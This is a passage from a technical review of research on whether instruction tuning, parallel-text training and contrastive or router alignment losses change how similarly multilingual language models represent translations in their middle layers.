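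Much of the 70B model's improvement may also have come from answering in the right language. A correct answer in German scores badly if the task requires English. In the base model, 60% of the incorrect answers to questions in other languages were in the wrong language, compared with 0.2% in the instruct version. This doesn't explain the 8B model's similar gain in F1, because only 0.3% of the 8B base model's incorrect answers were in the wrong language.

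### Recalling the same fact from a foreign name

If a model links the Arabic and English names for Paris to the same facts, it should complete "Paris is the capital of" the same way with either name. Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025) tested this in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* by replacing the subject of English statements with its name in one of 52 other languages.

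The score compares the model's most likely completions for the original and mixed statements, giving the most weight to the first choice. It is 1 if the two lists are identical, even if the answers are wrong, so it measures consistency rather than knowledge.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was no more consistent than its base model. Ai and colleagues also read out predictions layer by layer and found similar patterns in the two versions. In the 8B instruct model, consistency began to recover in the middle layers, but a bottleneck remained in the last layer.

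The apparent conflict with the late gain on XQuAD may come from a difference between the tasks. A model can copy the answer to an XQuAD question from the prompt, but it has to recall which country Paris is the capital of. Post-training could improve copying across languages without improving recall. The measures also differ, since one compares hidden states and the other compares lists of predicted words.

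In a second pair, mT0, which was instruction-tuned on tasks in many languages, was slightly more consistent than its relative mT5. Both are encoder-decoder models, which have one stack of layers for reading the input and another for writing the output. In the main text, however, the researchers compare mT0-base with the much larger mT5-XL, so the models differ in more than their tuning. They suggest that parallel examples in mT0's tuning data may have helped, or that the two model families had different proportions of multilingual text in pretraining.

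The researchers also measured CKA at each layer between the original statements and the mixed ones. In the larger Llama model, CKA rose until the middle layers. But for languages unlike English, it was close to the level they found after removing the subject. Most of each statement is the same English text in both versions, which could account for much of this similarity. The consistency test is therefore more informative than CKA. It shows no general benefit from instruction tuning, but it covers only isolated facts and names.

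### Which language the hidden states resemble

Bayazit and colleagues applied their probes to the base and instruct versions of Apertus 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and EuroLLM 9B to test whether instruction tuning moves hidden states towards English.

The instruction-tuned versions showed little systematic shift towards English compared with the base versions. The share of prompts that the probes assigned to the wrong language followed similar curves in both versions, as did the probes' uncertainty. Some models deviated in places, but the differences were modest on average.

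Post-training did change the models in other ways. The following figures show their accuracy on multilingual exam questions and the average number of bits they needed to predict a sentence in 21 languages. Fewer bits mean better prediction:

| Model | Exam accuracy, base → instruct | Bits per sentence, base → instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 53.1% → 55.0% | 138.3 → 169.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.9% → 52.8% | 148.8 → 152.9 |
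| EuroLLM 9B | 43.3% → 47.8% | 149.2 → 156.0 |

After post-training, all three models answered exam questions better but predicted ordinary sentences worse. In Apertus, the prediction loss, measured in bits, rose by 23%. The language estimates hardly changed, but this can't be because post-training had no effect on the models.

Apertus's post-training data was much less dominated by English than Llama 3's. If English-heavy data pulled the middle layers strongly toward English, the shift should be clearer in Llama 3. The two models gave similar results, which is evidence against a large effect, although two models are too few to establish how the language mixture matters.

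The probes could also miss a change in overlap, because translations can become more similar while their languages stay easy to tell apart. The evidence is therefore strong against a general switch to English in these models, but weaker against a change in the similarity of translations.

### The parts of the model that handle grammar

A model could also process different languages in similar ways, even if their hidden states differ. Each attention block contains several attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens in different ways. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, looked for the heads that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "I speak" and "he speaks".

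They gave the model a prompt for one subject, such as "he", and an otherwise identical prompt for another, such as "I". They then copied the output of a single head from the first run into the second and measured how far this restored the preference for the first verb form. Let *Δ* be the score of the first form minus the score of the second. The effect of the head is:

*recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_second) / (Δ_first − Δ_second)*

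If *Δ* is 4 in the first run, −2 in the second and 1 after the swap, the head has restored half the difference between the two runs. Repeating this for every head produces a map of the heads that matter in one language. The correlation between the maps for two languages shows whether the same heads tend to matter in both.

In six base models, the average correlation was 0.59 among languages whose verbs change with the subject. It varied considerably between language pairs and with the grammatical contrast. English became more similar to those languages in the third person singular, where its own verbs change. The similarity therefore seems to depend on whether two languages require the same grammatical operation.

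Gidi and colleagues compared five base models with their instruct versions: BLOOM 1.7B, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 1.5B. The changes were modest, and some correlations rose while others fell. They conclude that the similarity between languages was already present in the base models. In BLOOM 1.7B, it had tended to increase during pretraining.

This comparison covers the widest range of model families, and it measures parts of the model that affect its output. However, the correlation compares languages within each version, not the base model with the instruct model. If English and Spanish both relied on one head before tuning and both relied on a different head afterwards, their correlation could stay the same. The result therefore shows that sharing between languages was largely stable, but it doesn't establish that the circuits stayed the same.

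The correlation also covers all the layers together, so a gain in the middle could offset a loss near the output. Each prompt made the unusual request to conjugate a named verb, and the researchers kept only the cases that the model got right. Changes could be larger in ordinary sentences or harder cases.

### The earlier finding of shallow alignment

Before these studies, researchers mostly compared models' answers. In *Multilingual Pretraining and Instruction Tuning Improve Cross-Lingual Knowledge Alignment, But Only Shallowly*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested whether models performed equally well and answered consistently across languages, and whether they could use a fact learned in one language to answer in another.

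The last test used invented facts, such as the continent of a fictional place called Tempest Hollow. The researchers taught each model 400 such facts in English, together with translations of the names. They also taught it half of the facts in a second language and asked about the other half in that language. The score was the share of facts known in English that the model could also give in the second language, minus 0.05 for guessing.

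They compared two models based on the original LLaMA and two based on Llama 2. The table shows how the Chinese scores changed after tuning. For common-sense questions, 0 represents guessing and 100 represents ChatGPT's performance in English:

| Tuned model | Base | Chinese in the tuning data | Common sense | Consistency with English | Transfer of invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | LLaMA | No | +6.7 | +0.080 | 0.000 |
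| BayLing | LLaMA | Yes | +22.4 | +0.046 | 0.000 |
| Llama 2-Chat | Llama 2 | No | −19.0 | −0.020 | −0.015 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Llama 2 | Yes | +8.2 | +0.012 | −0.015 |

Tuning with Chinese data improved common-sense answers but not the transfer of new facts, so the researchers called the alignment shallow. The consistency scores, which measure the share of correct Chinese answers that matched the English ones, are less clear evidence for this. Llama 2 already scored 0.965, so tuning could hardly raise its score.

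German was a partial exception. After tuning on data that included German, Vicuna's transfer score rose by 0.07 to 0.13. The test may also have been too demanding, because the model had to translate the names of both the place and the continent. On an easier test about when fictional cities were founded, Llama 2-Chat scored 0.26 for German but only about 0.01 for Chinese.

These results come from models released in 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest. They measure behaviour, so they can't show what happened in the middle layers, where two languages could overlap even if a model failed to retrieve a newly learned fact. The study is a reminder that scores can improve in several languages without deeper sharing between them.

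### Findings of more overlap

Some tuning experiments report an increase in overlap. *LuxInstruct* (2025) is the clearest example for a language with little data. The overlap of Luxembourgish with English, French and German rose on average after tuning on data chosen for Luxembourgish.

*Tuning LLMs with Contrastive Alignment Instructions for Machine Translation* (2024) reports higher cosine similarity between parallel sentences in nearly all layers, including the middle ones, after the researchers tuned BLOOMZ on translation requests. They averaged the hidden states over each sentence's tokens and took the increase as a possible sign of greater overlap between languages. The result concerns only the similarity of translations, so a general rise in similarity between all sentences could also produce it. BLOOMZ was already instruction-tuned, so the comparison doesn't start from a base model.

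These findings show that tuning can affect the middle layers. They don't directly contradict the small changes found between released base and instruction-tuned models, because training on translation requests or data for a particular language is more likely to connect languages within a model than training on general, mostly English instructions.

The table puts the results side by side. "Late layers" means the last few layers before the output, and the final row is not a released base and instruct pair:

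| Models compared | Measure | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Instruct | Similarity ratio on XQuAD prompts | Same general pattern | Clear gain at the last token |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Instruct | Similarity ratio on XQuAD prompts | Same general pattern, more difference between languages for the English text | Severe drop remains |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Instruct | Consistency of predicted facts | Similar pattern | No gain |
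| mT5 and mT0 | Consistency of predicted facts | Similar pattern | Slight gain in overall consistency, with different model sizes |
| Apertus 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and EuroLLM 9B, each with its instruct version | Estimated language of the hidden state | Little systematic change | Little systematic change |
| Five pairs from BLOOM, Gemma 2, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2 | Correlation between languages' attention-head maps | No separate result, small mixed changes overall | No separate result, small mixed changes overall |
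| BLOOMZ before and after translation tuning | Cosine of translations | Increase | Increase in nearly all layers |

Llama 3.1 8B appears in three of these comparisons, so the evidence is better for it than for any other model. All three are compatible with a stable pattern in its middle layers. They are evidence that tuning did not create that pattern, but they don't rule out a moderate increase or decrease in the similarity of translations.

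### Why released pairs cannot isolate the cause

A released instruct model reflects its developers' combined choices of instructions, languages, amount of training and any further training stages. If instruction tuning lowered the gap between translations and unrelated sentences by 0.05 and preference training then raised it by 0.05, comparing the released pair would show no change, even though both stages had an effect.

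The two models based on Llama 2 in the 2024 table show how much these decisions can matter. The Chinese common-sense score fell by 19 points in Llama 2-Chat and rose by 8 in Vicuna, so each result alone could suggest a different effect of post-training. Vicuna's tuning data included Chinese, but the two models also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the Chinese data made the difference.

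The base model may also have already been trained on data that affects overlap. Near the end of pretraining, EuroLLM's developers added texts aligned across several languages. If such texts increase overlap, the base model already reflects this, and later tuning may increase it less. Another developer might use similar material only after releasing the base model, so it would count as pretraining in one pair and post-training in the other.

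A small difference in overlap between a base model and its instruct version could also be due to chance, because repeating the tuning might change the overlap by as much. Even Mukherjee and colleagues' English-only models differed from one random seed to another. Instruct models tuned from the same base should differ less than models trained from scratch, but developers normally release only one instruct version from one main training process, which isn't enough to measure how much less.

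Averaging over only the questions a model answers correctly can reverse the apparent direction of a change. Suppose a base model answers 100 easy questions correctly, with an average gap of 0.30. After tuning, the gap on those questions is 0.32, and the model also correctly answers 100 harder questions, on which the gap has risen from 0.15 to 0.20. The average over all 200 correct answers is 0.26, lower than the base model's 0.30, although overlap rose in both groups. Comparing only the questions that both versions answer correctly would avoid this, but would leave out the harder questions that tuning helped with.

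To find the cause, researchers have to tune copies of one base model in ways that differ in a single respect, such as the languages of the instructions. Repeating each tuning run several times would show whether the difference was larger than chance alone would produce.

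## Tuning experiments that change the overlap

Some researchers have tuned copies of one model on different data, which makes it easier to tell what changes the overlap. Tuning on a single language lowered the overlap, ordinary training for one task left it about the same, and training that directly rewarded similar hidden states for translations usually raised it considerably. Most of the models had already been post-trained, so the results mainly show the effect of further tuning, which may differ from the effect of a base model's first instruction tuning.

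### Tuning on one language

Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models*, tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on mathematics problems with written-out solutions. Each run used only one of ten languages, with about 7,400 examples available per language. They then measured overlap on 997 parallel sentences in 31 languages.

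For this they introduced Interlingual Local Overlap (ILO), the score that Holmström and colleagues later applied to individual tokens. It combines the share of a language's sentences that have neighbours from several other languages (*B*) with the share of other languages that appear among those neighbours (*R*):

*ILO = 2BR / (B + R)*

Wilie and colleagues looked at ten neighbours of each sentence and counted the sentence towards *B* if those neighbours included at least five other languages. Suppose that 40% of the Swahili sentences meet this condition, and that all 30 other languages appear at least once among the Swahili sentences' neighbours. Then *B* is 0.4, *R* is 1 and ILO is 0.57. If tuning halves *B* and *R* stays at 1, ILO falls to 0.33. *R* will rarely change much, so a drop in ILO mostly means that fewer sentences have neighbours from at least five other languages.

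After tuning, ILO was clearly lower than in the base model from layer 4 in Llama and layer 6 in Gemma, and it stayed below the base model's level in every later layer. The loss therefore began before the middle layers and continued through them. This happened with every training language. Using 5 or 20 neighbours instead of 10 changed the ILO values but not the pattern.

Wilie and colleagues then repeated the tuning with the early layers frozen, so that training could not change their parameters. They also froze the token embeddings, the final normalization and the output table. With the first 12 of Llama's 32 layers frozen, ILO stayed close to the base model's level throughout the model. This was guaranteed in the frozen layers, because the same parameters turn the same text into the same hidden states. The result for the later layers is more informative, because they kept their overlap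 even though training could still change them.

The table shows Llama's accuracy on mathematics problems, averaged over the ten training languages:

| Frozen layers | Accuracy in the training language | Accuracy in the ten other languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 16.0% |
| First 4 | 35.9% | 20.2% |
| First 8 | 34.6% | 21.2% |
| First 12 | 33.8% | 22.1% |
| First 16 | 29.4% | 18.0% |

Freezing up to 12 layers improved accuracy in the other languages and barely reduced it in the training language. The benefit was largest in the languages where the model was weakest. Training Llama on English without frozen layers lowered its accuracy in Bengali from 11.6% to 6.4%, while training it with 12 frozen layers raised that accuracy to 20.4%. Freezing 16 layers gave the later layers a lower ILO than ordinary tuning did. Accuracy in the training language also dropped, so part of the weaker transfer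 probably came from the model learning less mathematics.

These results make early layers a likely source of the damage, but they don't establish that using a single language caused it. No run trained on all ten languages together, and equally intense mathematics training might have lowered ILO with any mix of languages. All the frozen runs also kept the embeddings fixed, which could account for some of the protection. Wilie and colleagues found mostly the same language pairs at the top of the similarity ranking in the released base and instruct versions of the same two models, so broader post-training doesn't seem to change the languages' relative similarity much.

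### Training for a single task

In *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Liu and Niehues tuned the instruct versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on slot filling, once in English only and once in five languages. Neither kind of training noticeably changed how well the models' hidden states could be used to match sentences with their translations. With the five-language training, average accuracy in retrieving translations went from 39.1% to 39.4% in Llama and from 21.4% to 20.9% in Qwen.

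The two studies may disagree because of how strongly they changed the models. Liu and Niehues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original table of parameters *W* as it is and trains only a small addition to it:

*W′ = W + BA*

*B* and *A* are two narrow tables. If their width is 8 and the full table is 4,096 by 4,096, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Wilie and colleagues apparently trained every parameter they hadn't frozen, which allows much larger changes.

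The difference could also come from the measures, since a constant shift between languages lowers ILO but can leave retrieval unchanged. English-only tuning may therefore move the representations of different languages apart without changing how they are arranged within each language. Nobody has checked this by applying both measures to the same tuned model.

Liu and Niehues's result shows that adding languages to the training data is not enough to improve retrieval. Training on the same task in five languages did not make the model process them more alike, because it had already reached a stable arrangement that the task did not require it to change.

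### Instructions in one language and answers in another

*LuxInstruct* is a collection of instructions and answers for Luxembourgish, a language with about 400,000 speakers. The answers are in Luxembourgish, but most of the instructions are in English, French or German. The researchers wanted to know whether these mixed-language pairs connect Luxembourgish to the other languages better than pairs written entirely in Luxembourgish.

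They tuned six instruct models with LoRA on 8,000 examples each, using a different instruction language in each run. The answers, which came from the Luxembourgish Wikipedia, were always in Luxembourgish. They then calculated CKA between Luxembourgish and each of the other three languages from FLORES sentences. These are the averages of the three scores:

| Model | Before | Luxembourgish instructions | English | French | German |
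|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

CKA rose in every run, but most of the increase did not depend on combining two languages. Averaged over the six models, tuning entirely in Luxembourgish produced about three quarters of the gain from English instructions. The models had seen little Luxembourgish before, so training on more of it probably helped make their representations of it more regular.

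The scores for individual language pairs also count against the idea that pairing instructions in one language with answers in another brings those two languages closer together. If that were the main effect, German instructions should have raised the overlap between German and Luxembourgish the most. But English instructions raised it more than German ones did in all six models, and Luxembourgish instructions did so in five. The researchers suggest that a closely related language such as German may be a less useful partner. But French is not closely related to Luxembourgish, and French instructions still raised the overlap between those two languages less than English instructions did in four of the six models.

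This might be because the researchers measured CKA only at the last layer, where the hidden states determine the next word and therefore its language. A model that has learned to follow German text with Luxembourgish may end up with different final states for German text, even if its middle layers process the two languages as before. For the same reason, these gains are not evidence of more overlap in the middle layers.

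The gain from tuning only in Luxembourgish does not necessarily conflict with the losses that Wilie and colleagues found after tuning on one language, because ILO averages over 31 languages, whereas the CKA scores cover only pairs that include the language in the training data. Tuning on Luxembourgish could bring it closer to English while making other pairs, such as Thai and Polish, less alike. The studies also differ in layer, measure and training method.

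### Parallel text as training data

A more direct way to connect languages is to train on the same content in several of them. Shen, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *From Unaligned to Aligned*, built a collection of translated TED talk transcripts covering 113 languages, with up to 50 versions of the same sentence. They continued pretraining an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and Qwen 2.5 14B on 5 million tokens of this text. For comparison, they trained other copies on the same amount of non-parallel multilingual text.

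They tested overlap on 100 sentences in each of 32 languages:

| Measure | Llama: before | Llama: unrelated text | Llama: parallel text | Qwen: before | Qwen: unrelated text | Qwen: parallel text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of translations | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| CKA | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Correct translation ranked first | 9% | 7% | 13% | 12% | 14% | 19% |
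| Correct translation in the top ten | 35% | 33% | 39% | 36% | 38% | 42% |

Training on the parallel text raised all four scores in both models, while training on the other text changed them little and inconsistently. A general rise in cosines is unlikely to be the only cause, because it would not improve retrieval. But the gains were small, and even after training, the models ranked the correct translation first less than a fifth of the time.

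The two training sets also differed in their source, as well as in whether the text was parallel. The parallel sentences came from TED talks, as did the test sentences, while the other training sentences came from a web collection. The model trained on talks may have represented the test sentences better because it had just seen similar text. Shuffling the TED transcripts so that no sentence appeared with its translations would have kept the subject matter the same. Shen and colleagues also report one score per model for each measure, rather than a score for each layer, so the results don't show in which layers the overlap increased.

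### The same parallel text as different instructions

In their second set of experiments, Shen and colleagues turned their parallel text into four instruction-tuning tasks and tuned the instruct versions of both models on each. The tasks were translating a sentence from one or more languages into others, paraphrasing a sentence in another language, naming the topic of a sentence given in several languages, and rating from 0 to 1 how similar sentences in different languages were.

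Tuning on translation increased overlap the most as measured by SVCCA, which reduces the hidden states in each of two languages to their main directions and then finds combinations of those directions that correlate between the languages. Tuning on similarity rating hardly increased overlap, which is surprising because that task requires a model to compare meanings across languages.

Shen and colleagues think a similarity score contains too little information to teach the model how two sentences correspond. The amount of feedback probably matters as well. When the model learns to translate, it gets feedback on every token it predicts from the foreign sentence, whereas the answer in the rating task is a single number. For sentences that are all translations of each other, that number may almost always be the same.

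The models' accuracy on exam questions in low-resource languages followed a similar order:

| Tuning task | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0% | 63.6% |
| Translation | 45.3% | 68.5% |
| Paraphrase in another language | 42.5% | 64.3% |
| Naming the topic | 40.7% | 62.6% |
| Rating similarity | 40.0% | 61.3% |

The two tasks with short answers made both models slightly worse. Tuning on all four tasks together gave 43.1% in Llama and 64.9% in Qwen, less than tuning on translation alone. The models seem to benefit mainly from writing a sentence in one language when given it in another, since including parallel sentences in the instruction evidently isn't enough.

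An older experiment with translation instructions had a similar result. *Tuning LLMs with Contrastive Alignment Instructions for Machine Translation* tuned BLOOMZ on about 4.5 million sentence pairs that connect English with 24 languages missing from its pretraining data. This raised the cosine similarity between translations in nearly all layers. It also improved translation quality, with the BLEU score (which counts shared word sequences) rising from 3.6 to 11.5 for translation out of English and from 6.7 to 18.6 for translation into English.

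The researchers also tried a true-or-false task. They gave the model a sentence, its translation and a word from each, and it had to judge whether the two words corresponded. Training on this task alone barely helped translation out of English and lowered the score for translation into English to 5.3. Combining it with ordinary translation instructions raised the score out of English slightly further, to 12.3.

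Adding the true-or-false task also raised cosines further in layers 4 to 7 and lowered them in layers 29 and 30, the last two. The languages thus became more alike soon after the input and less alike where the model has to write in one of them, which suits translation. A uniform rise in all cosines could not produce this pattern. But the additional rise came before the middle layers, at relative depths of about 0.13 to 0.23.

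### Rewarding similarity directly

All of these methods leave it to the model to discover that similar hidden states are useful. Liu and Niehues instead added an objective that measures the similarity of translations in a middle layer and rewards the model for increasing it. Training alternates between this objective and the ordinary task. An alignment step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of 32 sentence pairs, each consisting of a sentence and its translation.
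2. Run each sentence through the model separately and average its tokens' hidden states at layer 16 of Llama's 32.
3. Compare each sentence with its own translation and with the other sentences in the batch, using cosine similarity.
4. Calculate the loss, an error score that is low when the translation stands out from the rest.
5. Adjust the LoRA parameters to reduce the loss, then return to the task for the next step.

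For a sentence with averaged hidden state *s* and a translation with averaged hidden state *t*, the loss is:

*loss = −log [ exp(cos(s, t) / τ) / sum of exp(cos(s, v) / τ) over all candidates v ]*

The candidates include *t*. The temperature *τ* sets how strongly the loss concentrates on the candidates with the highest cosines. Suppose *τ* is 0.1 and there are three candidates, with a cosine of 0.90 for the translation and 0.80 for each of the other two. The fraction is then 0.58 and the loss is 0.55. If training lowers the other two cosines to 0.50, the fraction rises to 0.96 and the loss falls to 0.04.

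If all three cosines rose by 0.05 instead, the loss would not change. The objective therefore rewards a larger gap between translations and unrelated sentences, and the model can't minimize the loss by making all of its hidden states alike. The loss at layer 16 affects the layers above it only by changing their inputs, since calculating it doesn't involve their parameters.

For slot filling, the researchers aligned English with five languages in which an older model had done badly: Welsh, Javanese, Japanese, Swahili and Tagalog. A few hundred sentence pairs were available for the languages with the least data. The table compares task training alone with task training plus alignment. The slot-filling scores are F1, and the retrieval scores average over layers and over pairs of the 20 languages:

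| Model and training | Languages in the task data | 15 other languages | The five aligned languages | Retrieval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, task only | 76.6 | 60.2 | 51.7 | 39.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, with alignment | 77.0 | 61.7 | 55.5 | 73.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, task only | 76.3 | 53.5 | 41.6 | 20.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, with alignment | 77.0 | 55.3 | 46.5 | 20.5% |

In Llama, retrieval accuracy nearly doubled, but task performance improved much less. Task scores rose by 3.8 points in the five aligned languages and by only 0.4 in the ten languages that appeared in neither the task data nor the alignment data.

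Qwen's results don't fit the idea that more overlap caused the better scores. The aligned languages gained 4.9 points, more than in Llama, but retrieval accuracy didn't rise. Liu and Niehues point out that many of the languages started at 0%, where improvement is harder. The correct translations may have moved up the ranking without reaching first place. Or the added sentences may have helped in some other way, such as by giving the model practice with Welsh and Swahili.

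### The same sentence pairs with and without the alignment loss

Liu and Niehues's translation experiment gives the clearest evidence about which ingredient matters. There, the sentence pairs for the alignment objective were the same ones that the model was learning to translate, so the data stayed constant and only the objective changed. These are the retrieval accuracies across nine languages:

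| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | 36.5% |
| Translation | 55.3% | 38.8% |
| Translation with alignment loss | 84.5% | 75.6% |

Training on translation alone raised retrieval accuracy by two to four points. Adding the loss raised it by a further 29 points in Llama and 37 in Qwen. Some test sentences also appeared in the translation data, which may have inflated the scores after training. But both kinds of training used that data, so the repeated sentences can't easily explain the large difference in their results.

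Translation itself improved much less. For three languages outside the training data, Llama's score for translating out of English rose from 79.6 to 80.7 on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality. Qwen's score stayed at 76.9, although its retrieval accuracy had almost doubled. As in the other experiments on whether overlap helps, a large increase in similarity did not guarantee a better result.

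### How far the effect spreads

The alignment loss also increased overlap between languages that were never paired in training. In a version without task training, Liu and Niehues used sentence pairs from just one language and English. Retrieval accuracy among 20 languages rose from 39.1% to 71.9% with German, 72.9% with Spanish and 72.7% with Chinese. It reached 80.2% with Arabic, Spanish, Russian, Chinese and Swahili together.

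The model can't have learned what Welsh or Thai words mean from German sentences. It must already have had much of the information needed to match Welsh and Thai sentences, but other features of the hidden states obscured it. Training with this loss probably made the model give more weight to meaning in general and less to features that many unrelated sentences share. This would also explain why so few sentence pairs were enough.

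The subject matter of the training sentences affected retrieval accuracy somewhat. Accuracy was 77.7% after training on German–English pairs from FLORES, the collection the researchers also used for testing, compared with 71.9% for short sentences for language learners and 68.5% for transcripts of talks. Most of the gain remained even when the training and test sentences were very different.

The choice of languages to align mattered more for the task. Aligning languages with little training data raised average F1 in the 15 other languages from 60.2 to 61.7. Aligning medium-resource languages raised it to 61.4, and aligning high-resource ones raised it only to 60.4. The high-resource languages already overlapped well with English, so there was little to gain from bringing them closer.

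The choice of layer had a clear effect on overlap but a less clear one on transfer:

| Where the loss applies in Llama | Effect on retrieval across the layers | Slot filling, other languages | Translation, new languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task training only | Little change | 60.2 | 79.6 |
| Layer 8 | Small gain | 58.0 | 80.1 |
| Layer 16 | Gain at layer 16 and in several layers before it | 61.7 | 80.7 |
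| Layer 32 | Gain mainly at the last layer | 62.0 | 80.2 |

Increasing overlap worked best at the middle layer, except in slot filling, where average transfer was 0.3 points higher with the last layer. That difference is too small to decide between the two, but Liu and Niehues prefer the middle layer because its benefits were more even across languages. The result at layer 8, which was worse than task training alone, is more informative. Forcing languages together too early in the model may interfere with combining tokens into words.

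Developers can also add this kind of overlap to a model they have already tuned. Liu and Niehues trained one set of LoRA parameters for the task and another for alignment, then took a weighted average of the two. Transfer on slot filling was 61.3, close to the 61.7 from joint training. In a harder task with longer texts, five languages outside the task data gained only 0.5 points on average, while the languages in the task data lost 1.0, mostly because of Chinese.

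### Aligning the choice of experts

Averaging hidden states over a sentence loses information, especially when a tokenizer splits words into many pieces. *Cross-Lingual Alignment for Decoder-Only Models using MoE Routers* therefore proposes using router weights, averaged over a sentence, as the target for mixture-of-experts models. Each layer's router assigns each expert a weight for every token, so the average shows how much the model used each expert.

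The new objective makes these averages more alike for translations. If *p̄* is the average for the English sentence and *q̄* the average for its translation at one layer, the total loss is:

*loss = prediction loss + α × mean of KL(p̄ ‖ q̄) over the chosen middle layers*

The prediction loss is the ordinary next-token loss, and *α* sets the strength of the added term. The English sentence is only a reference, so training adjusts how the model processes the other language. The researchers applied this method to four post-trained models and seven languages, with 200,000 parallel examples per language.

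With the additional loss, routing became more similar to the routing for English for every model and language, though by very different amounts. The comparison models, which trained on the same target-language text without that loss, barely changed which experts they used. Similarly, in *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, a Qwen model with further pretraining had the same peak in shared routing between Hebrew and English in the middle layers as one without it.

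In Qwen3 30B, the hidden states for Telugu, Kyrgyz, Kannada and Thai also became more similar to the English ones, as measured by a version of CKA that compares individual tokens. Training only the routers had much smaller and less reliable effects on task scores. The researchers conclude that the benefit came mainly from changes in the hidden states that the routers receive.

For one model, Marco-Nano, they compared the router loss with a loss on averaged hidden states. The scores below are averages over benchmark tasks, so they measure performance rather than overlap:

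| Training of Marco-Nano | Sinhala, five tasks | Hungarian, six tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 36.3 |
| Prediction only | 26.1 | 37.4 |
| With hidden-state loss | 26.3 | 36.9 |
| With router loss | 26.8 | 38.1 |

In one model, the router loss did better in both languages, but by only 0.5 and 1.2 points. The results across 14 combinations of model and language are more convincing. The router loss beat ordinary prediction training in 13 of them and tied in one, with an average gain of 0.9 points.

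The weak result for the hidden-state loss is only limited evidence against Liu and Niehues's method. Their loss compares each translation with unrelated sentences, while the loss in the Marco-Nano experiment apparently used only the cosine between translations. A model can raise that cosine by making its representations of all sentences more alike, which wouldn't help it match meanings. The researchers also had to multiply this loss by 5,000 to give it enough weight, compared with 10 for the router loss. Its small size suggests that the cosines were already close to 1, as expected from anisotropy.

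The router loss doesn't use unrelated sentences either. The researchers rely on another part of mixture-of-experts training to prevent every sentence from using the same experts. This part encourages models to spread their tokens over all the experts. Measuring how similar the routing became for unrelated sentences would show whether the change was specific to translations.

### Which ingredient moves the overlap

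An explicit loss that separates translations from unrelated sentences has the strongest effect. The translation experiment used the same sentence pairs with and without the loss, so the effect is hard to attribute to anything else. The amount of data can't explain it either, because a few hundred pairs per language changed retrieval far more than millions of tokens of parallel text did in Shen and colleagues' models, although those models and test sentences were different.

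Training on parallel text without such a loss has a smaller effect, which depends on the task. Training the model to write translations helps more than training it to judge them. The instruction format itself seems to matter little, since training on the slot-filling examples, which were also requests and answers, didn't change retrieval.

The effect of the language mix is harder to assess. Training on Luxembourgish increased its similarity to other languages at the last layer, training on one language reduced ILO from the early layers on, and training on five languages instead of one made no visible difference to retrieval. These results may all be correct, since they concern different measures and layers, but they don't support a general rule that multilingual instructions raise the overlap in the middle layers or that English-only instructions lower it.

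Ordinary instruction tuning is unlikely to greatly increase the overlap, because general instruction data contains few translation pairs and the training doesn't reward similar hidden states. This is consistent with released models, whose middle layers are mostly stable between the base and instruct versions. Tuning could still reduce the overlap if developers trained all of a model's parameters intensively on one language.
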